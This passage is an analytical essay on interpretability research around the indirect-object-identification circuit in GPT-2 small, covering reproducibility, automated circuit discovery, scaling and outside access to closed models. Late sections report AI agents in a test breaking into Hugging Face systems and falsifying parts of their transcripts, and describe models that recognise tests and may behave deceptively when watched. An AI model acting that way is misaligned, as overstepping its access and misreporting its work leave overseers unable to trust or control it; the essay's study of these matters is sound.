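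"Only in principle" means that the developer would first have to fix certain problems. The model behind a name can change or disappear. A commercial product may also add hidden instructions, filters, web search or an undisclosed way of choosing words, so an outsider can't tell which results come from the language model. These additions would undermine the sampling method above, which depends on seeing the model's own probabilities.

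Michaelov and colleagues also report that some commercial interfaces to closed models return probabilities for the text the model produced. But they know of none since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, that gives the probability of any token the user chooses or of all possible tokens. They also know of none that exposes internal states. So even the logit difference, the most basic measurement in the IOI work, is not reliably available, because "John" may be too improbable to appear in the output.

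An outsider could instead ask a chatbot who received the drink. Michaelov and colleagues warn against this kind of substitution in grammar tests, because asking a model which of two sentences is grammatical measures something different from comparing the probabilities it gives them. In the IOI case, a good answer would show that the system can answer a question about the sentence, but not how the model predicts the next word.

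Their verdict on closed models may be too strict for simple comparisons. If a prompt with an extra "Mary" and a control with an extra "John" go to the same system on the same day, in random order, a large difference between the responses is still good evidence about that system, though it doesn't establish which part of the system is responsible or whether the result will hold next month.

### Why a fixed checkpoint matters

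The IOI circuit describes one checkpoint, meaning one saved set of a model's weights. A label such as "9.9" identifies a particular head only within that checkpoint. Further training can change what a head does even if its label stays the same, as Chhabra and colleagues saw with backup head 10.10. A developer who quietly updated a model could therefore make a published circuit wrong without outsiders knowing.

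Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether numbers are prime, on which the results for two commercial models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

GPT-2 small allows a much closer comparison. Wang and colleagues reported in 2022 that it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, which means between 650 and 750 errors, given rounding. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues counted 884 errors in another 100,000. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between samples of this size. The model is the same, so the difference presumably comes from the prompts or the code, and the lists of names, places and objects are obvious candidates. With a closed model, outsiders couldn't rule out a change in the model itself.

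A developer can replace or withdraw open weights, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record when and where they downloaded a model and to keep a copy if the license allows it. Differences in hardware and numerical precision can also affect results, most easily on prompts where the two names have nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues state the precision they used, which makes their count easier to reproduce.

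The techniques in the table also can't answer questions about how the model acquired the circuit. For example, the finished weights aren't enough to determine whether dropout produced the backup heads. Models such as Pythia and OLMo are better suited to such questions because their developers also publish training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints.

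## What makes this a landmark of outside research, and what did it owe to frontier developers?

The IOI study had five authors, Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, who all listed Redwood Research as their affiliation. Redwood, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started in 2021 and relied mainly on grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Shlegeris was one of Redwood's leaders, and Steinhardt was also a professor at UC Berkeley. Wang, Variengien and Conmy were at the start of their research careers.

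Redwood was investing heavily in interpretability at the time. Alongside the IOI results, it advertised REMIX (the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment), a research sprint planned for January 2023 where newcomers could do the same kind of work. Applications closed on November 13, 2022, less than two weeks after the IOI paper came out.

By the end of 2023, Redwood had shifted its main focus to AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if the model is trying to get around its safeguards. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* suggests that Redwood stopped doing interpretability because its goals are easier to reach by other means, but this is an outsider's guess. In 2022, the IOI team already suspected that most behaviors of language models come from huge numbers of small correlations spread across the network, which would make them much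 harder to trace than IOI.

### What came from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI trained GPT-2 small and chose to publish its weights. It released the four GPT-2 models in stages during 2019 because it worried that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce misleading text:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million (GPT-2 small) |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
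| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private. GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. The Redwood team therefore studied a model that was more than three years old and far behind the best ones.

Other groups had published models of similar size by 2022, so the team could have worked without OpenAI's, though it might have found a very different circuit. In Nanda's walkthrough of the work, Conmy suggests studying GPT-Neo, an open model of the same size that does IOI through a combination of MLPs. He adds that a family of models trained at Stanford all seem to do the task in the same way. These are brief remarks in a list of project ideas, but they suggest that the 26 heads are partly a product of how OpenAI trained this model.

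Many of the concepts also came from frontier developers. Chris Olah and others at OpenAI described circuits in image-recognition networks in 2020. Their circuits connected individual features, while Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads, a coarser unit. The QK and OV matrices and induction heads came from Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. The test that used repeated random tokens to confirm the induction heads came from a 2022 paper by Olsson and others, also at Anthropic.

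The software was EasyTransformer, a library that lets researchers read and overwrite a model's activations. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, where Nanda had been one of Elhage's co-authors. The library is now called TransformerLens, according to its *Getting Started* page. In the documentation, Nanda describes becoming extremely frustrated with open-source tools while trying to do independent research. Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, heavily inspired the library's core features, according to the same documentation. Redwood added its own functions and published its experiments in a modified copy of the library.

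Nanda was independent when the IOI results appeared and joined Google DeepMind around February 2023, according to the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023). So the software didn't come from a frontier developer, but its author had worked at one and learned there what such a tool should do.

| What the study used | Who supplied it | At a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI | Yes |
| The idea of a circuit | Olah and others at OpenAI | Yes |
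| QK and OV matrices, induction heads | Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic | Yes |
| EasyTransformer | Nanda, modeled on an Anthropic tool | Indirectly |
| Causal mediation analysis for language models | Vig and colleagues | No |
| The choice of task, path patching, the three tests and the conclusions | Redwood | No |

None of this dependence gave a developer any control over the study. OpenAI couldn't take back weights that people had already downloaded, and Redwood needed nobody's permission to run an experiment or report that its own circuit had failed a test. But the dependence did limit the team to a model that a developer had been willing to give away.

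The work can therefore reasonably be called outside research, in the sense that people outside the frontier developers asked the question, designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. But without the earlier work at OpenAI and Anthropic, the team would first have had to develop a way to describe what attention heads do.

### Praise and peer review

Nanda supported the paper early, recording two long videos about it with Wang, Variengien and Conmy and calling it a good illustration of how to reverse-engineer real models rigorously. In a later review, Nanda counted it among the best interpretability papers of 2022 and credited it with popularizing the study of one narrow set of prompts at a time, but found it hard to read. Nanda was close to the work, having written the software and commented on a draft.

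ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2023, along with a study by Nanda, Steinhardt and others of how a small network learns modular arithmetic. Researchers in the field regard these as the first mechanistic interpretability papers at a top conference, and their acceptance helped the subject gain academic standing.

The peer reviewers were more critical, and one objected to the definition of the task. The November 2022 version describes IOI as predicting that the final token is the indirect object, and says that the sentence "should be completed with" Mary. But the main results only concern whether "Mary" scores higher than "John". According to a researcher who helped answer the reviews, the team clarified this distinction only near the end of the process, because of that reviewer. The same reviewer questioned using the average logit difference, which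 lets errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The conference's program chairs asked for a stronger, more critical discussion of limitations and told the team to justify its claims or tone them down. The team weakened several strong claims in response.

The workshop abstract describes IOI as a task that "requires logical reasoning", but the November 2022 version does not. The reviewers may not have prompted this change, since there is no evidence that they did and the abstract on the ICLR website still has the older wording.

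The researcher who helped with the replies later raised a broader objection that applies to most circuit research. Suppose random guessing gives a prediction error of 10, the full model 2.1, and a circuit 2.6. The circuit has recovered 7.4 of the full model's 7.9-point improvement, or 93.7%. But a model a hundred or a thousand times smaller might also have an error of 2.6, so the missing 6.3% could include everything that makes the larger model more capable. The IOI circuit's 87% is a share of a logit difference, not of prediction error, but it has the same weakness, because the percentage doesn't show how hard the rest is to explain.

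### Teaching materials and later corrections

Beginners can repeat much of the work in a web browser. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that runs on Google Colab, tries to replicate the circuit analysis. ARENA, a set of online courses in AI safety research, includes a longer replication by Callum McDougall with exercises and solutions. TransformerLens now loads more than 9,000 open models, but its introductory example still uses GPT-2 small.

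These materials made it cheap to check the original account, and people with very different affiliations did so:

- **Independent researchers.** ronakrm, in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ran all 9 million prompts that the original BABA templates, names, places and objects can produce. The model failed on a significant fraction of the names, and did so badly with "Lisa" that ronakrm concluded it doesn't do IOI for that name at all.
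- **Universities.** Franco and Crovella (Boston University) traced signals smaller than a head, Shi and colleagues (mostly Columbia) ran the statistical tests, and Nainani and colleagues (University of Massachusetts Amherst) found the missing connections on prompts that repeat both names.
- **Small laboratories.** Variengien tested the circuit with causal scrubbing at Redwood, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit, worked with Shi.
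- **Google DeepMind staff.** Nanda co-wrote the studies of copy suppression, of misleading patches along a direction, and of the side of "and" that a name is on.

Everyone on this list could use the same weights as Redwood without needing its cooperation. But the groups overlap. Conmy worked on copy suppression with McDougall and Nanda, and later joined Google DeepMind. Garriga-Alonso had helped develop causal scrubbing at Redwood. Much of the scrutiny therefore came from a small community whose members knew one another, although the university groups extended it well beyond them.

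### Automating the search

The manual search took a lot of judgment, so researchers soon tried to automate it. Conmy and four others did this in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC. Like the original team, ACDC starts at the output and works backward:

1. Choose a component and one of the connections that feed into it.
2. Replace what that connection carries with its value on an altered prompt.
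3. If the model's output barely changes, delete the connection. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Repeat for the remaining connections, then move to an earlier component.

The researcher sets how large a change counts as "barely". On another GPT-2 small task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

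ACDC is slow on large models because it tests connections one at a time. Attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut that Nanda proposed in 2023, is much faster. Both methods need a suitable set of altered prompts, such as the ABC prompts.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, removed the need for altered prompts by adding noise to every head's output:

```
new output = λ × real output + (1 − λ) × noise
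```

The noise has the same average and spread as the head's normal output. Each head has its own λ between 0 and 1. An optimizer adjusts all the λs together to keep the model's predictions close to the originals while letting as little information as possible through the heads. If noise can replace most of a head's output without harming the predictions, that head's λ falls. The heads with the highest λs form the circuit.

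Bian and colleagues compared methods by how well each one sorted heads into those inside and outside the published IOI circuit, which they treated as the right answer. IBCircuit matched the published circuit better than ACDC, attribution patching and subnetwork probing (which learns an on-off mask for the components), but ACDC did better on the year task.

The comparison is fairly coarse because Bian and colleagues varied circuit size in steps of 10% of the components. For 144 heads, the two smallest sizes are about 14 and 29, so no tested circuit had exactly the published 26 heads.

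Other methods recover very different shares of the circuit. Brunello and colleagues' search found nearly all of its nodes, while Franco and Crovella's tracing missed almost a third of it. These scores depend on both the method and how good the published circuit is.

### The trouble with an incomplete answer key

If an automated method selects 30 heads, including 24 of the 26 in the published circuit, it is scored as finding 92% of the correct heads and wrongly including 6 of the other 118 (5%). But if those six include heads 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which later researchers linked to some of the model's errors, at least three real discoveries have been counted as mistakes. A method that returned exactly the original 26 would get a perfect score despite missing those three heads.

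The published circuit, when used as an answer key, also includes heads that a good method might reasonably leave out. Eight of its 26 heads are backup name movers, which matter mostly after someone removes the main name movers. A method that correctly identified the other 18 as the important heads in the intact model would recover only 69% of the circuit.

Miller and colleagues showed that the same program can have two correct circuits under two kinds of ablation, so a method that uses one kind may score lower against a reference circuit based on another. If researchers keep adjusting their methods until they recover the IOI circuit, those methods may just reproduce one team's choices from 2022.

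The comparison still has some use. A method that missed all three name movers would almost certainly be bad, because the evidence for those heads is strong. But small differences in score are hard to interpret when nobody knows how many of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

Circuits can also be judged by what they do, which doesn't require a published circuit for comparison. Bian and colleagues also compared circuits of equal size by their logit differences and by how closely their predictions matched the full model's. By logit difference, IBCircuit did best with few heads, but other methods overtook it above about 90 heads.

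The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which a large group of researchers released in 2025, also scores circuits mainly by how well they reproduce the model's behavior at different circuit sizes. IOI is one of its four tasks, partly because researchers had already studied it extensively. Attribution and mask-learning methods did best at finding circuits. In a separate test of how well methods locate a particular variable inside a model, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activations.

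These scores change with the type of ablation, as the disputes over the 87% showed, but a method doesn't lose points for finding something the original team missed.

### AI agents that already know the answer

A published circuit is even less reliable as an answer key when the system being tested may have been exposed to it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers work at universities in Israel and the United States, but both the agent's underlying model and the model that judged the agent, OpenAI's GPT-5, were commercial products. Outside research of this kind depends on frontier developers for its tools as well as the models it studies.

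The agent received 20 prompts and the list of components in a known circuit, and had only to explain what each component did. It worked on one head at a time, proposing three to five hypotheses, choosing experiments, reading the results and revising its ideas until it reached a conclusion. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, write new prompts, and use the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate values directly into scores for possible next words. It averaged 14.2 requests over 4.5 rounds per component.

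Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 judged which published description each explanation matched best. The study covered six circuits, including IOI in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For GPT-2 small, the researchers used 18 heads in six classes and left out the backup name movers.

The agent did fairly well but did not consistently match the human explanations. It was also not clearly better than a simpler system in which Claude explained a fixed set of experimental results in one pass.

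In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies the person who isn't performing the action and raises the score of that name. This describes the head's behavior on most IOI prompts, but the choice between the names depends largely on the S-inhibition heads, which influence 9.9 through its query. An agent that studies each head separately can easily attribute to one head an effect that depends on others.

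Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison with human explanations. Some of those explanations are doubtful. For example, earlier researchers had labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but across 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Comparing final answers also ignores whether the agent designed good experiments.

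The most serious problem was memory. When the researchers simply asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without web access or experiments, it listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads, previous token heads and induction heads correctly. It added two wrong heads to the duplicate token class. GPT-5 also recalled much of the circuit, but attributed it to "the Anthropic 'A Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2' work". Its account of the heads was partly wrong too:

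| Heads | Role according to GPT-5 | Role in the published circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9 | Name movers | Name movers, along with 10.0 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Backup name mover |
| 10.7 | Lowers the subject's score | Lowers the indirect object's score |
| 7.6, 7.9 | S-inhibition | 7.9 is S-inhibition; 7.6 isn't in the circuit |
| 5.8, 6.9 | Induction | Induction |
| 0.1, 0.10 | Previous token | Duplicate token |

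Nine of the ten heads belong to the circuit, far more than guessing would produce. The mistaken credit may come from the many Anthropic papers that use the same vocabulary.

Memory was hard to detect from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis, and it mostly avoided the published terms, though in one explanation the simpler system described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Claude also knew most of the published account but didn't reproduce it perfectly. It said it didn't know the published circuit for tracking which object is in which box, but it guessed a mechanism broadly like the real one.

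Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude was using the experiments at all by mixing scrambled results with the real ones. Its performance barely changed until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then fell sharply. Claude can't have relied on memory alone, since it would then have done equally well with entirely scrambled results. But its stable performance below 70% could mean either that it recognized the pattern despite the scrambling or that it filled the gaps from memory.

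Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers swapped the QK matrices of each pair of heads, then separately the OV matrices, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The average of the two changes gives the distance between the heads. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own class and far from those in other classes. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1:

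| Grouping of the IOI heads in GPT-2 small | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 | |
| Wang and colleagues' classes | 0.21 | |
| Agent | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Single-pass system | −0.08 | 0.21 |

The original classes scored 0.21, well above random groupings, which is independent evidence that they reflect real similarities between the heads. The score is still modest, so the classes aren't sharply separated.

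For GPT-2 small, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the original classes, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. For IOI in Pythia-160M, the correlation was only 0.03. Either the swap test or the published grouping must be a poor guide to that model's heads, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

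## Could outside researchers do the same on a production model?

We could learn more about today's models from the IOI circuit if larger models completed the sentence about Mary and John in a similar way. Wang and colleagues checked this only briefly. In GPT-2 medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, they again found that few heads directly affected the logit difference. Not all of those heads attended to the two names, so the name movers may not have exact counterparts in the larger model.

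Other researchers later traced the relevant heads in GPT-2 medium. But Schiffman (2026) says in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* that this kind of tracing hasn't carried over to larger models. Schiffman looked for something that different models might share even if their heads differ.

### A similar core in six models

Schiffman's method, Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), searches a layer's activations for a small set of directions that meet two conditions. The activations must vary along them from prompt to prompt, and that variation must affect the answer. It works as follows:

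1. Run the model on many prompts, record the activations at one layer and token position, and subtract their average. This gives a matrix H.
2. For each prompt, calculate the gradient of the answer's score with respect to those activations. This gives a matrix J.
3. Multiply the two and apply singular value decomposition. A direction that never varies, or never affects the score, adds nothing to the product.
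4. Keep the strongest r components and convert them back into directions in the activations. Together, these directions form the core.

```
H · Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ
core   = span( Hᵀ · U_r )
```

The first condition gives some protection against the misleading patches that Makelov and colleagues described. In their three-unit network, the ACE direction would combine the first and third units and give no weight to the second, which never varies. Patching along it therefore can't activate the false route through the second unit.

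Schiffman applied ACE to GPT-2 small, medium and large, LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (9 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion). The Qwen2.5 model, the largest, has about 260 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in which name was repeated.

A core taken from END alone had 7 to 21 dimensions. Reversing the activations along it reversed the model's answer, but removing it did little harm. This resembles the knockout of the name movers, though Schiffman suspects that the computation is spread over several layers. The next attempt therefore used two cores, one at the second occurrence of the subject's name (S2) and one at END. On new sentences with new names, the results across the six models were:

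| Change to the activations | AUC |
|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores at S2 and END | Above 0.99 |
| Reverse either core alone | Below 0.07 |
| Remove both cores | 0.53 to 0.69 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 here means that the model consistently scores the wrong name higher than the right one. On the original team's prompts, removing both cores gave AUCs of 0.52 to 0.71.

The S2 cores came from layers 25% to 50% of the way through each model, and the END cores from layers 72% to 88% of the way through. In a 12-layer model, these ranges correspond to roughly layers 3 to 6 and 9 to 11. This fits the published circuit well, since GPT-2 small's induction heads act at S2 in layers 5 and 6 and its name movers act at END in layers 9 and 10.

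Schiffman also fitted a matrix A that predicts the state of the END core from the state of the S2 core:

```
END core ≈ average END core + A × (S2 core − average S2 core)
```

When Schiffman replaced the S2 core with its value from the paired prompt, the matrix A predicted 61% to 87% of the resulting change at END, even though it had been fitted without interventions. A matrix taken from a different model still predicted 60% on average, compared with 77% for the model's own matrix. When the alignment between the models was shuffled, the matrix predicted 0%. These results are the best evidence so far that unrelated models pass the information from S2 to END in a similar way.

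The transferred matrix works only after a researcher aligns the two models' activations, because the two store the information along different directions. The cores also vary in size. Between 6 and 51 dimensions were enough to do the task, but stopping a model from doing it meant removing between 16 and 143.

Schiffman suggests that the surplus may come from weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Suppose a model needs a total signal of 3. One mechanism of strength 3 incurs a penalty of 3² = 9, while three equivalent mechanisms of strength 1 incur a total of only 1² + 1² + 1² = 3, so weight decay favors copies. In small transformers trained on modular addition, long training with weight decay increased the core from about 15 to 50 dimensions, and turning the penalty off kept it compact. Weight decay could also have helped produce the backup name movers, but this experiment didn't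 test them.

A core is a less detailed explanation than a circuit because it doesn't identify the heads that write to it or read from it, so we can't tell from these results whether Qwen2.5 has name movers or S-inhibition heads. The paired prompts also change the position signal and the token signal together, so they don't separate the two, but there is a hint that both exist. To reverse the answer reliably at S2, Schiffman had to add both the average difference between paired prompts and the difference between the two names. The average difference should contain little about individual names, so it may correspond to the position signal, and the difference between the names may correspond to the token signal.

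### Anthropic's attribution graphs

All six of those models have public weights. The nearest equivalent to the Redwood work on a commercial model came from the model's developer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) and case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025).

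The method starts with a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, that learns to imitate the MLPs. It has millions of features, but only about a hundred are active at any one token position. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalizes having many features active at once, so the features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives what Anthropic calls the replacement model.

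The replacement is far from perfect. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so they left out the easiest cases. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement and build a graph from it:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scaling in its layer norms. Hold these fixed.
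2. Add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, to supply the missing part. The final output now matches the original's exactly.
3. Use backward passes to calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer. With attention held fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. Remove the least influential features and connections. This leaves about a tenth of the features and loses roughly 20% of the behavior explained.
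5. Label the remaining features, group similar ones by hand, and test the resulting explanation on the original model.

One case study uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favor "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features instead, it answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain if the model had only memorized the link between Dallas and Austin, although the graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

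Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and describe them as proof that particular mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Holding attention fixed has a large cost for a task like IOI. A graph of our sentence could show information about "Mary" reaching END, but not why END attends to "Mary" instead of "John", which is the main thing the Redwood circuit explains. The two methods leave out nearly opposite parts of the model:

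| | Redwood's circuit | Anthropic's graphs of Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Attention heads at particular token positions | Learned features, grouped and labeled by people |
| Scope | One task, averaged over many prompts | Many behaviors, one prompt at a time |
| Not explained | What the MLPs do | Why the model attends where it does |
| Validation | Knockouts, with numerical tests of the whole circuit | Changes to chosen features, compared with what the graph predicts |
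| Who can repeat it | Anyone | Anthropic, or someone it gives access to |

Anthropic's interventions are only a partly independent check on the graphs. They hold activations before a chosen layer at set values, so some of the effects on earlier features agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output, which don't have this problem.

The main obstacle for outsiders is access to the model. Repeating the Haiku study would require Haiku's internal activations on billions of tokens, its gradients, and the ability to overwrite activations during a run. Without these, outsiders can browse the published graphs but can't make new ones. A well-funded university group could manage the computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for Google's open Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, for the 2-billion-parameter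 version and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, or about one day and 20 days on a machine with eight such GPUs. This is far more than the few minutes Redwood's path patching would need, but the group could then use the transcoder for any number of prompts.

### What outsiders can do with open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced software that makes attribution graphs for open-weight models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship program led the project with Decode Research, an outside group. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the software in *circuit-tracer*. A user supplies a single prompt and gets a graph, without having to design ABC prompts or choose a measure of success. The software handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open tools stopped at 2 billion. People without a GPU can use it through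 Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features.

The software can trace a model only if someone has already trained transcoders for it. A 2026 list on the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, an installable version of the software, includes Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion, and Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion. The Gemma 3 models need a slower part of the software that is still experimental.

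Outside researchers have also started to address the gap left by fixed attention. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, added features that stand in for the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that anyone can now make graphs with these features for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs list what contributes to a feature's attention from one position to another, so in principle they could cover both the choice of "Mary" and the copying of the name. But Qwen3-1.7B is a small model, with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

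For the largest open models, outsiders have lists of features but no comparable map of the connections. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two public sparse autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes later, similar work on Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

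Goodfire recorded the activations of one layer on 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 terabytes after compression. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could finish in about six hours. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations and used its features to change the model's written reasoning while the model ran. This shows that outside researchers can read and overwrite activations in a very large model, but features from a single layer don't explain how the model arrives at an answer.

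| Open model | Parameters | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | A circuit of named heads, tested many times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | Graphs that include attention |
| Gemma 3 | Up to 27 billion | Graphs with attention held fixed |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | Cores for the IOI task |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Public feature dictionaries |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | A feature dictionary for one layer |

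The accounts generally become less detailed as the models get larger, partly because of the engineering, which is improving quickly. The software that runs large models efficiently usually exposes only the residual stream, which is too coarse for studying single heads. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents open software that reads and overwrites 34 kinds of internal value and gives matching results on more than 50 models. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes text over 40 times as fast as the standard research library. Neuronpedia also lets visitors browse more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

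Outsiders can also study open models that are not far behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights that month. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it ranked third on a general index of model ability and first among open models. K3 is also a commercial service, so its open weights give outsiders access to a production model. They don't yet have a tested circuit for a model of this size.

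### What access to closed models is on offer

Outside testers of closed models have mostly worked with text inputs and outputs. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the deepest access that OpenAI had given outside evaluators: the ordinary interface, the same interface without safety filters, and a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests. The longest continuous access before a release was between two and three weeks. Such access helps testers find out what a model will do, but it would not have let them ablate any of the model's components.

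*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three levels of access and links them to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining the word. The last column of the table below applies the levels to the IOI experiments.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might suit | IOI work it could allow |
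|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text, with minimal background information | Minor updates and low-risk models | Adversarial prompts |
| AL2 | Some scores or activations, with substantial information | Significant jumps in ability | Logit differences, perhaps attention patterns |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and further training, with comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or when a release depends on the result | Probably path patching |

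The main objection to AL3 is security. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or use a version without safeguards to cause harm, and even a model's output probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. The proposal would let evaluators run experiments through a controlled interface without giving them the weights, much as NDIF does for open models, and would add legal agreements and records of what each evaluator did. By the proposal's own account, some of the privacy technology is still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, sets out the risks of each type of access in a matrix developed with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes beyond access to models and calls for outsiders to check companies' safety claims and practices using non-public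 information.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous behavior, argues that outside evaluators now need white-box access because models are increasingly able to recognize when they are being tested. A deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognizes a test, so its transcripts would look reassuring. Evaluators with access to the model's activations might be able to tell that it had recognized the test, even if its text gave no sign of this.

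Redwood itself was in this position in 2026. In July, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Redwood and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that their evidence was mainly the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation" or "interpretability".

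In 2022, Redwood could run any experiment it liked on a harmless model. Four years later, it had a much more important question about a production model but couldn't test an answer on the model itself. Even access might not have been enough. Henry also cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long chains of reasoning.

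Developers have since offered more access. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators with employee-like access, and an open letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to internal systems in October.

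This could be a big change, but outsiders who are treated like employees won't necessarily be able to patch activations. Many employees can read internal documents and use unreleased models but don't have the tools for that. There seems to be no clear public example yet of a frontier developer letting outsiders do a circuit study on a closed production model.

### The arguments for inside and outside research

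The strongest reason for developers to do this work themselves is that some important behaviors occur only in their models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. Anthropic used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Outside researchers can use the published code on open models, but they couldn't have discovered this about Claude before its release.

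This advantage may be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models write out less of their reasoning, people who can read only the text will miss more of it. Developers also have more people and computers for the work. *Circuit Tracing* lists 27 authors, who had support from other teams at Anthropic, while the IOI paper lists five.

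The Redwood case supports part of this argument. The team depended on developers for its model and many of its concepts, and its method of tracing individual heads hasn't scaled far. But the case doesn't support the idea that only developers have the means to do such work, since a small team with little computing power was enough. Small-scale work was still possible after 2022, as Schiffman showed by comparing six models alone at a genomics institute, without external funding.

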